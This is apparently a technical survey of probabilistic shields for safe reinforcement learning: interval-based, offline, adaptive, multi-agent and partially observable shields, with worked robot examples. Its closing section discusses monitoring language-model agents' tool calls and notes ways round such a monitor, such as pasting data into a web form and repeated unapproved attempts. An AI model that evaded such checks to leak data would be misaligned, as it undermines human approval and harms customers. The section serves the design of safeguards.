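With intervals, we can find the maximum by giving every next state its lower bound, then assigning the remaining probability to the states in order of value, highest first, filling each up to its upper bound. For example, if an action leads to Pit with probability between 0.01 and 0.05, to Ledge with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise to Hall, the worst distribution gives Pit 0.05, Ledge 0.3 and Hall 0.65. The definition allows these probabilities to change from one visit to the next. The real probabilities stay fixed, so the calculation can overstate the risk but never understate it.

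For the robot, the only unknown is the chance of a fall. Hoeffding's inequality gives a two-sided 95% interval of p̂ ± √(ln 40 / (2N)), where p̂ is the observed frequency of falls and N is the number of departures from Ledge. The next table assumes that p̂ and the true probability are both 0.1. After taking the allowed shortcuts, the robot takes one more with the probability shown, which uses up the rest of its budget.

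| Departures observed | Upper bound | Shortcuts allowed for ν = 0.2 | Probability of one more | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.236 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.114 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 59,400 | 0.1056 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Probability known exactly | 0.1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The shield is safe in every row, but with little data the robot takes much less risk than permitted. Its discounted reward is about 13.1 with 1,000 samples and 14.1 when the transition probabilities are known exactly.

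Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary here because it doesn't account for how little the frequency of a rare event varies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the count. With these intervals, about 11,700 departures are enough for two shortcuts. But about 1,170 of those departures end in Pit, so the data must come from a simulator or from accidents that have already happened.

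### What the confidence level covers

A model with many transitions needs many intervals, and all of them have to be correct at once, so the usual method divides the allowed probability of error among them. A grid with 225 states and five actions has 253,125 possible transitions if its graph is unknown. By Hoeffding's formula, 95% confidence in all the intervals together then requires 4.4 times as many samples per action as 95% confidence in a single interval. The increase is modest because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions.

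One misleading data set can make the shield unsafe in every later run. Averaged over possible data sets, a shield with ν = 0.2 and 95% confidence has a violation probability of at most 0.95 · 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.24. With ν = 0.01, the bound is about 0.06, most of which comes from the chance of misleading data. A designer who sets a strict threshold should therefore also raise the confidence. In the robot's case, going from 95% to 99.9% only roughly doubles the number of samples.

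The soundness theorem assumes that the true probabilities lie in the sets and that the computed upper bound on the worst-case violation probability from the initial state is at most ν. Every policy that respects the budget then satisfies the rule in the real environment with probability at least 1 − ν, during and after training. If the bound exceeds ν, there is no shield, and the engineer has to collect more data or accept more risk.

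The theorem on reward states that, under stronger assumptions, the shielded agent can come close to the best safe policy, with an error that shrinks as the intervals narrow. It requires the condition on simplified models described earlier and an initial bound strictly below ν. For undiscounted reward, it also requires a finite environment, a bounded total reward, and the same set of possible transitions throughout the robust MDP.

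For realistic amounts of data, the theorem's error bound is too large to be informative. With 59,400 samples, it guarantees that the robot loses at most about 49 in discounted reward, but the best safe policy earns only about 14. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 would take roughly 2.5 billion samples. The table suggests that the actual loss is tiny, so the theorem is useful mainly as proof that the method converges.

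### Tests with 10 to 20,000 samples per action

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields on six tasks with an overall confidence of 95%.

| Task | States in the shield's model | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, limited use of the fast mode | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, random danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Grid with bombs | 225 | 0.5 |
| Grid with bombs, treatment required soon after contact | 4,950 | 0.01 |
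| PAC-MAN, one ghost | 4,624 | 0.05 |
| PAC-MAN, slippery floor | 4,624 | 0.5 |

Experiments compared the robust shields with two budget shields, one that used the observed frequencies and one that had the true probabilities. The frequency-based shield often earned high rewards, but it frequently violated the threshold with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met the threshold at every sample size for which they existed. On the slippery version of PAC-MAN, none existed for the smallest samples because the sets of transition probabilities were too wide for any shield to meet the threshold. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of the shield that had the true probabilities.

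The evaluation ran only 15 episodes per configuration for each of three random seeds. A policy that violates the rule in 5% of episodes has a 10% chance of completing all 45 without a violation, so the tests could not reliably confirm a limit of 0.01. The evidence for safety at the strict thresholds therefore comes from the proof.

The method also needs a lot of data. At 20,000 samples per action, the 225-state grid alone takes 22.5 million samples, and the simulator must be able to start from any state. Two related methods use data that are easier to obtain but give weaker guarantees.

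| | Robust shielding | Offline shielding | Adaptive shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Samples of every action in every state | A fixed log of earlier runs | The agent's own training episodes |
| Prior knowledge | Possible transitions, or p_min | Possible transitions | Possible transitions |
| Shield computed | Once, before training | Once, before training | Repeatedly during training |
| Risk limit | For the whole run | For each action separately | For each action separately |

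### Shielding from a fixed log

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains only on recorded runs. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from these runs. They build Hoeffding intervals for all transition probabilities and calculate the worst-case probability that the agent reaches a target without entering an unsafe state. The shield allows an action if this probability exceeds 1 − θ when the agent takes that action and makes the safest choices afterwards.

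With the stated confidence, every allowed action also passes this test in the real environment. But like the δ-shields, this shield does not account for past risk, so it does not limit total risk. With θ = 0.2 and 1,000 observed departures from Ledge, the shortcut's worst-case risk is 0.143, so the shield allows the shortcut on every visit.

If no action in a state passes the test, the shield allows actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one. The theorem excludes such states by assumption.

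Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with two existing methods for improving on the policy that produced the log. One of them, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), keeps the old policy's probabilities for actions that rarely appear in the log and optimises the rest. If the old policy was unsafe, the new one repeats its mistakes where data are scarce. The shielded version therefore first removes the actions the shield blocks from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.

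The experiments covered four tasks with between 26 and about 118,000 states, each repeated 1,000 times. With small logs, the shielded methods earned more reward on average and usually also in the worst 1% of runs. With large logs, the difference mostly disappeared. On the largest task, a version of PAC-MAN with two ghosts, even the worst 1% of shielded runs earned more than the average unshielded run at every log size.

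These results are weaker evidence about safety than about reward. The researchers inferred safety from the average reward, because only unsafe states had negative rewards. A negative average proves that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a policy can enter them and still have a positive average.

In a frozen lake environment with holes, policies learned from small amounts of logged data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The specification required them to reach the goal, so they violated the specification without taking any blocked actions.

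Some shielded policies also got worse with more data. The threshold θ stayed fixed while the intervals narrowed, so more actions passed the test and the shielded version of the old policy earned less. With small logs, the wide intervals had made the shield more cautious than the threshold required.

### Updating the shield during training

A robot that starts without a log or a simulator has to collect data while it acts. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues study this case in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026. The agent trains with Q-learning and counts the transitions it sees. By default, the algorithm computes a new model and shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if its estimated risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action meets this limit, it allows the safest ones.

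The researchers compared three ways to estimate the model. The first gives each transition probability a single estimate, smoothed by adding imaginary observations in advance. The second uses Hoeffding intervals and is the only one with a guarantee for finite data. The third, which they use by default, starts with a wide interval and averages each end with the observed frequency, giving the starting interval the weight of five to ten observations.

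The default intervals shrink quickly. If the interval for a fall starts at 0.01 to 0.99 and is given the weight of ten observations, then after 100 falls in 1,000 departures it runs from 0.099 to 0.109. The interval from Hoeffding's inequality runs from 0.057 to 0.143. The narrower interval lets the agent do more, but it excludes 0.12, which would not be a surprising true value given the data.

Even with Hoeffding intervals, the guarantee holds for one model at a time. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the algorithm computes nine shields from data. If each has a 10% chance of being based on a wrong interval, the chance that at least one is wrongly based may be much higher. A designer who wants all nine to be valid with 90% confidence has to divide the 10% chance of error among them.

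A cautious shield also makes learning harder, because it blocks actions whose risk is unknown and so the agent never collects the data that might show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. On two of the five test tasks, agents that always obeyed the shield missed better routes.

The random steps rule out a strict guarantee during training. Even if the shield blocks the shortcut in Hall, the robot takes it on one visit in 60. Over 100 visits, this gives it a 15% chance of falling.

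In most of the tasks, agents with an adaptive shield violated the rule about as often during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. The final policies varied more. In "gravity", where an agent collects rewards near a dangerous centre, unshielded agents learned policies that failed in 99.2% of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, but the reward fell from 30.4 to 8.3. A shield with the true probabilities had a similar failure rate of 4.5% and a reward of 19.9, so much of the lost reward came from not knowing the probabilities. In an aircraft task, the adaptive policies failed in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit for each decision was 5%.

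The length of the lookahead made a large difference in two tasks. Each cell gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes.

| Lookahead in steps | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.6, 40.1% | 24.6, 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.6, 40.1% | 19.4, 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.6, 40.1% | 13.6, 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.1, 0.0% | 8.3, 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.1, 0.0% | 1.2, 1.5% |

In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a dangerous but more rewarding one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. Shielded agents with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer took the dangerous road and failed as often as unshielded agents.

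The best interval between shield updates depended on the task. Updating every 500 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the reward from 57 to 85 in a task with sinkholes, but lowered it from 5.3 to −10.5 in a task with a stationary predator. Each new shield changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt its policy, and the first update often caused a temporary drop in reward.

### Shields from learned latent models

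All three methods assume a finite list of states that the agent can recognise. When the agent sees only camera images, for example, a neural network can learn to compress each image into a short vector, called a latent state, and predict the next one. Galesloot and colleagues cite 2022 work on latent shielding by He, León and Belardinelli, in which the shield uses these latent states to simulate possible futures and estimate how likely an action is to cause a violation.

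Such a shield doesn't need a hand-made model or a list of possible transitions. But Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields built on learned dynamics generally lack guarantees for finite samples. More simulation doesn't fix this. If the network has learned that the robot falls from Ledge with probability 0.05 when the true value is 0.1, a million simulated departures will give an estimate very close to 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the simulation error, but no comparable bound is available for the network's error, which depends on how the network generalises.

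### Why no sample size works everywhere

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin prove their impossibility result with pairs of environments that look alike until a rare event occurs. Suppose the robot is in a room with two identical doors and must keep trying one or the other. At each attempt, one door opens onto Charger with probability p, the other opens onto Pit with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The rule is G ¬Pit. A robot that knows the right door satisfies it with probability one.

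After N attempts, the robot has seen neither door open with probability at least (1 − p)^N. It then has to guess, and no method of guessing does better than one half in both versions of the room. To choose well with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is 22 attempts if p = 0.1 and 2,302 if p = 0.001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of attempts is enough for every room. In experiments, published learning algorithms also needed far more samples to reach a 90% success rate as p fell.

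Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula except those that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "do not enter Pit in the first 100 steps". The result still applies to "charge at least every 100 steps", because that requirement covers the whole infinite run despite its deadline. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), several algorithms presented as learning LTL objectives instead optimise substitute objectives, which match the formula only in a limit that the algorithms' settings never reach.

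Robust shielding is consistent with this theorem, because the theorem concerns finding a nearly optimal policy and a shield can be sound without one. In the room with two doors, before either has opened, any choice might lead to Pit, so the worst-case violation probability is 1 and the method reports that no shield exists. In Hall, where the robot can keep working, the shield blocks the shortcut until the data justify taking it.

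Knowing the possible transitions solves the original puzzle immediately, because the robot then knows which door leads to Pit, but it does not solve every such puzzle. Suppose that when a door opens, the good one leads to Charger nine times out of ten and the bad one leads to Pit nine times out of ten. Both doors now have the same possible transitions, so the robot again needs a number of attempts that grows without limit as p shrinks.

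A known minimum transition probability does provide a limit. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that guarantees a nearly optimal policy when this minimum is known. The reward theorem for robust shields depends on the minimum probability through the expected time until a run is either lost or permanently safe, and this time matters when reward is undiscounted. The paper's general bound on it is |S| · |Q| / q^(|S| · |Q|), where |Q| is the number of automaton states and q depends on the smallest transition probabilities. With the robot's four states, an automaton with two states and q = 0.05, the bound is about 2 × 10¹¹ steps.

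## Limits of size, observation and specification in practice

The robot's world has only four states, the robot always knows which one it is in, and the label Pit is always correct. Few real applications have any of these properties. The absence of any one of them can make a shield impossible to compute or its guarantee misleading, even if the transition probabilities are exact.

### How the model outgrows the computer

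*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that an algorithm can compute a safety shield in time linear in the size of the model's graph. Large graphs still make this computation difficult.

One cause is the rule. Suppose the robot may not charge again until it has visited each of n rooms. For room i the formula is

G(Charger → X(¬Charger W Roomᵢ)),

where φ W ψ ("weak until") means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never holds. The whole rule is the conjunction of n such formulas, so its length is proportional to n. But the automaton has to remember which rooms the robot still has to visit, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets of rooms. Including the error state, it has 1,025 states for 10 rooms and more than a million for 20. If the designer fixes the order of the visits, the automaton only has to remember which room comes next, and 22 states are enough for 20 rooms. The robot then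 loses the freedom to choose its route.

The other cause is the number of components. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) studies a line of cars in which each car follows the one in front. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Velocities lie between −10 and 20 metres per second, and once per second each car changes its velocity by −2, 0 or 2. Each car therefore has about 16 possible velocities, and each gap has about 200 possible values when measured in whole metres.

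| Cars | Combinations of velocities | Combinations of gaps | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16² | 200 | 51,200 |
| 3 | 16³ | 200² | About 164 million |
| 10 | 16¹⁰ | 200⁹ | About 6 × 10³² |

The researchers tried to compute a single shield for three cars and stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. At that rate it would have taken more than two weeks. After they reduced the largest permitted gap to 50 metres, the computation took 78 minutes.

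Liveness rules also require solving a parity game. In Zielonka's method, each additional priority number in the parity objective adds a level of recursion, and each level may call the next about as many times as there are states. With 1,000 states, there can be about a million calls for two priority numbers and 10¹⁸ for six. The template tool PeSTel was usually far faster than this worst case. If solving the game still takes too long, a designer can replace the liveness rule with a deadline.

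The usual remedy for a large model is a safety abstraction, which leaves out everything that doesn't affect the rule, such as the dots in PAC-MAN. For a delivery drone, the survey suggests omitting the temperature and the destination. The designer must be sure that the omitted variables are irrelevant. If a heavy package lengthens the drone's braking distance, the model must either include the weight or use the longest braking distance for every flight.

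According to the survey, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may have far more. Shields that enforce a threshold on the whole run have not reached that size. The largest model that Heck and colleagues tested had about 87,000 states.

### One shield per agent

A separate shield for each car would need only the car's own velocity, the velocity of the car ahead and the gap between them. But in the platoon model, no such shield exists for the cars in the middle. Two cars that collide stop and no longer respond to control. A middle car cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after such a collision it can no longer guarantee its distance to the car ahead. Its shield must allow for anything the car behind might do, so no state is safe.

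Brorholt and colleagues get around this by working from the back of the line to the front:

1. The last car has nobody behind it. The algorithm computes a shield that keeps it at a safe distance from the car ahead, whatever that car does.
2. For the next car, the algorithm first removes every move that would break the last car's guarantee. It then computes a shield in the reduced model.
3. The algorithm repeats this for each car up to the front one, which no agent controls.

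The shields together provably enforce the global rule without any communication between the cars. The fixed order rules out circular arguments, in which each of two cars is safe only if the other is.

In the platoon, all controlled cars face the same problem, so one local shield works for all of them. Brorholt and colleagues computed it in 6.5 seconds and used it for nine cars behind an uncontrolled leader. With the reduced gap of 50 metres, the computation took 3 seconds instead of 78 minutes. The computation for a simulated chemical plant, in which ten storage tanks supply one another, took less than a second.

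Local shields can be stricter than the global rule. In the ten-tank plant, the global rule is that no tank may overflow and the last two must never run dry. Neither of those two can be kept from running dry unless the tanks upstream keep supplying it, so the researchers required that all ten never run dry. They wrote these local rules by hand and describe finding them as "an art".

Some problems have no natural order. Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a narrow doorway, and each can wait or enter. They collide only if both enter at once. A central shield would block only that combination. Two independent shields must each account for anything the other robot might do, so both block entering and neither robot ever gets through. If the second robot is guaranteed to wait, the first can enter safely.

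Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write such promises as safety formulas. A contract contains one formula for each agent. To test a contract, their algorithm

1. checks that the promises together imply the global rule;
2. builds the product of the environment with one automaton per promise;
3. repeatedly removes states until, in each remaining state, every agent has a non-empty list of actions and every combination from these lists keeps the run inside the remaining set.

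The contract is valid if the initial state remains. Agents may rely on one another's promises in a circle because the algorithm checks all the promises at once. Each agent must be able to work out its own list from what it observes.

In the largest test problems, the algorithm considered up to 12,001 contracts and found up to 390 valid ones. During training, a selection rule tries the valid contracts and favours those that have recently earned more reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so the agents never mix promises from different contracts. On three of the six simulated tasks, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rule. Where independent shields existed, agents with contracts earned more than agents using those shields and approached the reward of a shielded central controller. Agents with contracts are not guaranteed to find the best safe behaviour, since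 the list of valid contracts may not include one that permits it.

Contracts solve the coordination problem but not the size problem. The product in step 2 still contains the complete state of the environment, including the position of every agent, so for ten cars it would be at least as large as the model a central shield needs. The local models of Brorholt and colleagues avoid this only where the designer can find a suitable order and local rules. Both methods enforce only safety rules, so a contract allows the robot to go through the doorway but doesn't require it to.

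### Continuous positions and speeds

A real robot's position varies over a continuous range. The simplest approach is to divide this range into cells and treat each cell as a state. For the shield to be sound, the successors of a cell must include every cell that the robot could reach from any point in that cell.

Suppose a corridor ends in a drop after 10 metres. A step forward covers between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, and the robot can also stand still. A shield with access to the exact position allows a step as long as the robot has covered less than 8.9 metres. If the model instead divides the corridor into half-metre cells, the cell from 8.5 to 9 metres contains points from which a step may end in the drop, so the shield blocks the step throughout that cell. The robot therefore loses 0.4 metres in which a step would have been safe. Cells of 0.1 metres recover this distance, but the model needs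 five times as many.

Each added dimension multiplies the number of cells. Dividing each of the lunar lander's eight dimensions into 60 intervals would give about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ cells, compared with 3,600 for the two position coordinates that its template shield tracked. But without the velocities, that shield's model could not predict where the lander would go next.

Reachability methods avoid a grid over the whole space. They start from a set that contains the robot's current state and use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state it might reach. The shield can allow an action if this set doesn't touch the unsafe region and a known safe manoeuvre, such as braking, is available from everywhere the robot may end up. The survey cites a post-shield by Kochdumper and colleagues for nonlinear systems that represents such sets as zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes that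 a computer can store as a centre and a list of directions. Moving, stretching and adding zonotopes takes little computation. The survey also cites a Bayesian method by Fisac and colleagues for robots whose dynamics are uncertain.

Time is continuous too. A robot moving at 2 metres per second can roll into a hole half a metre wide between two checks one second apart, even if both planned positions are on solid ground. A grid model that records only the end of each step cannot detect this, but a reachability method can cover all the positions in between.

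The guarantee depends on the numbers in the equations. If a wet floor lengthens a step to 1.2 metres, a robot at 8.85 metres ends up beyond the edge, even though the shield calculated correctly. The guarantee also depends on how the algorithm finds the successors of a cell. Simulating a few starting points from each cell is fast but may miss a dangerous point between them, so proving such a shield safe requires a further argument about the points that were not simulated.

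### Agents that cannot see the whole state

Suppose that leaving Charger takes the robot to either North Hall or South Hall, which look identical. In North Hall, left leads back to Charger and right leads to Ledge. In South Hall, the directions are reversed. Both halls belong to the ordinary winning region, because a robot that could tell them apart would be safe in either. This robot can't, so neither direction is safe. If it has no way of finding out where it is, the shield must keep it from leaving Charger.

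For this reason, the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tracks the set B of all states in which the robot might be. After action a and observation z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and z is possible in s′}.

The shield allows an action only if every set of states it may lead to is winning, meaning that a single policy succeeds from all the states in the set. As in the fully observable case, almost-sure satisfaction depends only on what is possible, here including which observations are possible. The model may contain transitions that never occur in reality when the rule is one such as "never enter Pit", but not when it is "reach the goal", because such a transition could be the model's only route to the goal.

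The researchers tested the shield on six grid-based tasks. In one, a rover had noisy sensors for its position and fuel. In another, the agent had to escape from a faster robot that it could see only at close range. The next table gives the number of rule violations for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one violation possible per episode.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
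|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, telling the agent which states were possible helped it learn but did not keep it safe. The shield also rules out dead ends, so an agent that gives every allowed action a positive probability eventually reaches its goal with probability one, though, as with live groups, this guarantee sets no deadline. In the escape task, an agent that chose randomly among the allowed actions reached the exit in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without the shield.

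Tracking sets of states is slow because there can be so many of them. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, which for 401 states is about 5 × 10¹²⁰. Most of them never occur, but enough do to slow the computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore splits the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each part also includes the states just across its border, and its model ends at those states. The method computes a shield for every part and lets the agent take only actions that all these shields allow.

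| Task | States in whole model | Time for one shield | States in a part | Time for all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Maze with traps, 20 × 20 | 401 | Not finished | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Escape, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Escape, 10 × 10 | 16,391 | Not finished | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Interception, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
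| Interception, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Not finished | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The maze has far fewer states than the escape task but takes longer, probably because its agent sees so little. The agent can tell only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or somewhere else, so many different sets of positions remain possible.

Carr and colleagues claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones. Their table of computing times shows a smaller gain. Where the table gives both sizes, the largest model they solved in parts has 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest they solved whole. For one other task, a 16 × 16 escape, the whole model was too large to build.

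Splitting a model also requires care at the borders. Suppose Charger and Hall form one part and Ledge and Pit the other. The first part's model ends at Ledge, which the rule doesn't forbid, so its shield allows the shortcut. Once the robot is on Ledge, the second part's shield has no safe action to allow. The theorem for rules of the form "never enter a bad state" guarantees that no allowed action leads to such a state, but not that the robot always has an allowed action. Moving the border so that Ledge belongs to the first part solves the problem here, because that part's model then includes the fall. In general, the designer has to check that every set of states in which the robot may cross a border is winning on the other side.

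### Missing rules and wrong labels

A shield enforces a formula over labels such as Pit and Charger, but it has no information about what the designer meant by them. If workers open a stairwell in Hall and nobody adds it to the model, the shield lets the robot drive into it. In the survey's example of a vision system, a shield can keep the agent out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the system classifies an object correctly.

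A label can also mean less than its name suggests. In one task that Adalat and colleagues use, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until the team reaches the goal, a runner who is in or beyond a door must always have a way back. The label for "has a way back" comes from a search for a path around walls and closed doors that ignores the other robots. The runner therefore still satisfies the formula when another robot is blocking its only way back. This may be a reasonable simplification, because the other robot can usually move, but it means the proof does not guarantee that the way back is always clear.

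Random errors are easier to account for. Suppose a shield guarantees a violation probability of at most ν when every label is correct, and the probability of at least one wrong label during a run is η. The violation probability is then at most ν + η, because a run without wrong labels meets the proof's assumptions. With ν = 0.1, 1,000 steps and an independent error rate of 1 in 100,000 per step, the bound is 0.11. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, η is 0.63 and the bound is 0.73, which is too high to be of much use. The bound is pessimistic, since many wrong labels do no harm.

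A designer can also model the errors by treating a label as an observation that may be wrong. Tracking sets of possible states then works badly. Suppose a sign identifies North Hall and South Hall, and the robot's camera misreads it 1% of the time. Since each reading is possible in either hall, the set B contains both halls no matter how often the robot looks, and the shield never lets it move. With probabilities, three independent readings that agree reduce the chance of a mistake to about one in a million. But a shield that uses probabilities has to work with degrees of belief instead of sets. The threshold shields of Heck and colleagues and the budget shields assume that the current state is known, so both would need further work to handle degrees of belief.

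### From simulators to machines

The evidence for shields comes mainly from games, grid worlds and simulators. In one of the broader tests, Giacobbe and colleagues applied shields with a bounded lookahead to 31 Atari games (cited in Tappler et al., 2022, *Automata Learning meets Shielding*). The experiments with several agents and with partial observation described above also ran in simulation. The survey describes applications in robotics and autonomous driving as recent first steps, citing work on a flexible robot arm and on human-robot interaction.

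A shield may perform worse on a physical machine than in a simulator, because the simulator's source code defines both the transitions and the labels, and the researcher can copy them into the shield's model without error. Simulator tests show whether the algorithm works and how much it reduces the agent's reward, but not whether an engineer can write a correct model of a real warehouse, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

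Engineers could test that assumption directly by recording how often a machine makes a move that the model excludes. If 10,000 independent steps contain no such move, the rate is below 0.03% per step with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.03%, a run of 1,000 steps would still have a 26% chance of containing at least one. As with wrong labels, not every such move would break the rule, but the proof no longer covers the run after the first one.

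### Language-model agents

The same distinctions apply to agents that consist of a language model with access to tools such as email or a file system. Take the rule that the agent must not send customer data outside the company before a person approves it:

¬send W approve.

A small automaton can read the log of tool calls and block a call that would break the rule. It needs no model of the agent and no lookahead, because refusing the call is always possible and always satisfies the rule. If every call passes through this check, the log of every run satisfies the rule.

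This checks a rule but does not bound the probability of a data leak. The label "send" may miss other routes, such as pasting the data into a web form. A classifier may also have to decide what counts as customer data. If the classifier misses one case in a hundred and the errors are independent, an agent that makes 100 unapproved attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

A limit such as "data leak in at most 1% of sessions" requires a probabilistic model, with states that summarise the session so far and transition probabilities for what happens next. One could estimate these probabilities from past sessions, using the intervals used for robust shields. But if the model treats the agent's choices as random, the estimates apply only to one language model with one set of instructions and tools. If any of these changes, the old sessions no longer support the bound. The check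 on the log still works as long as the labels cover every tool.
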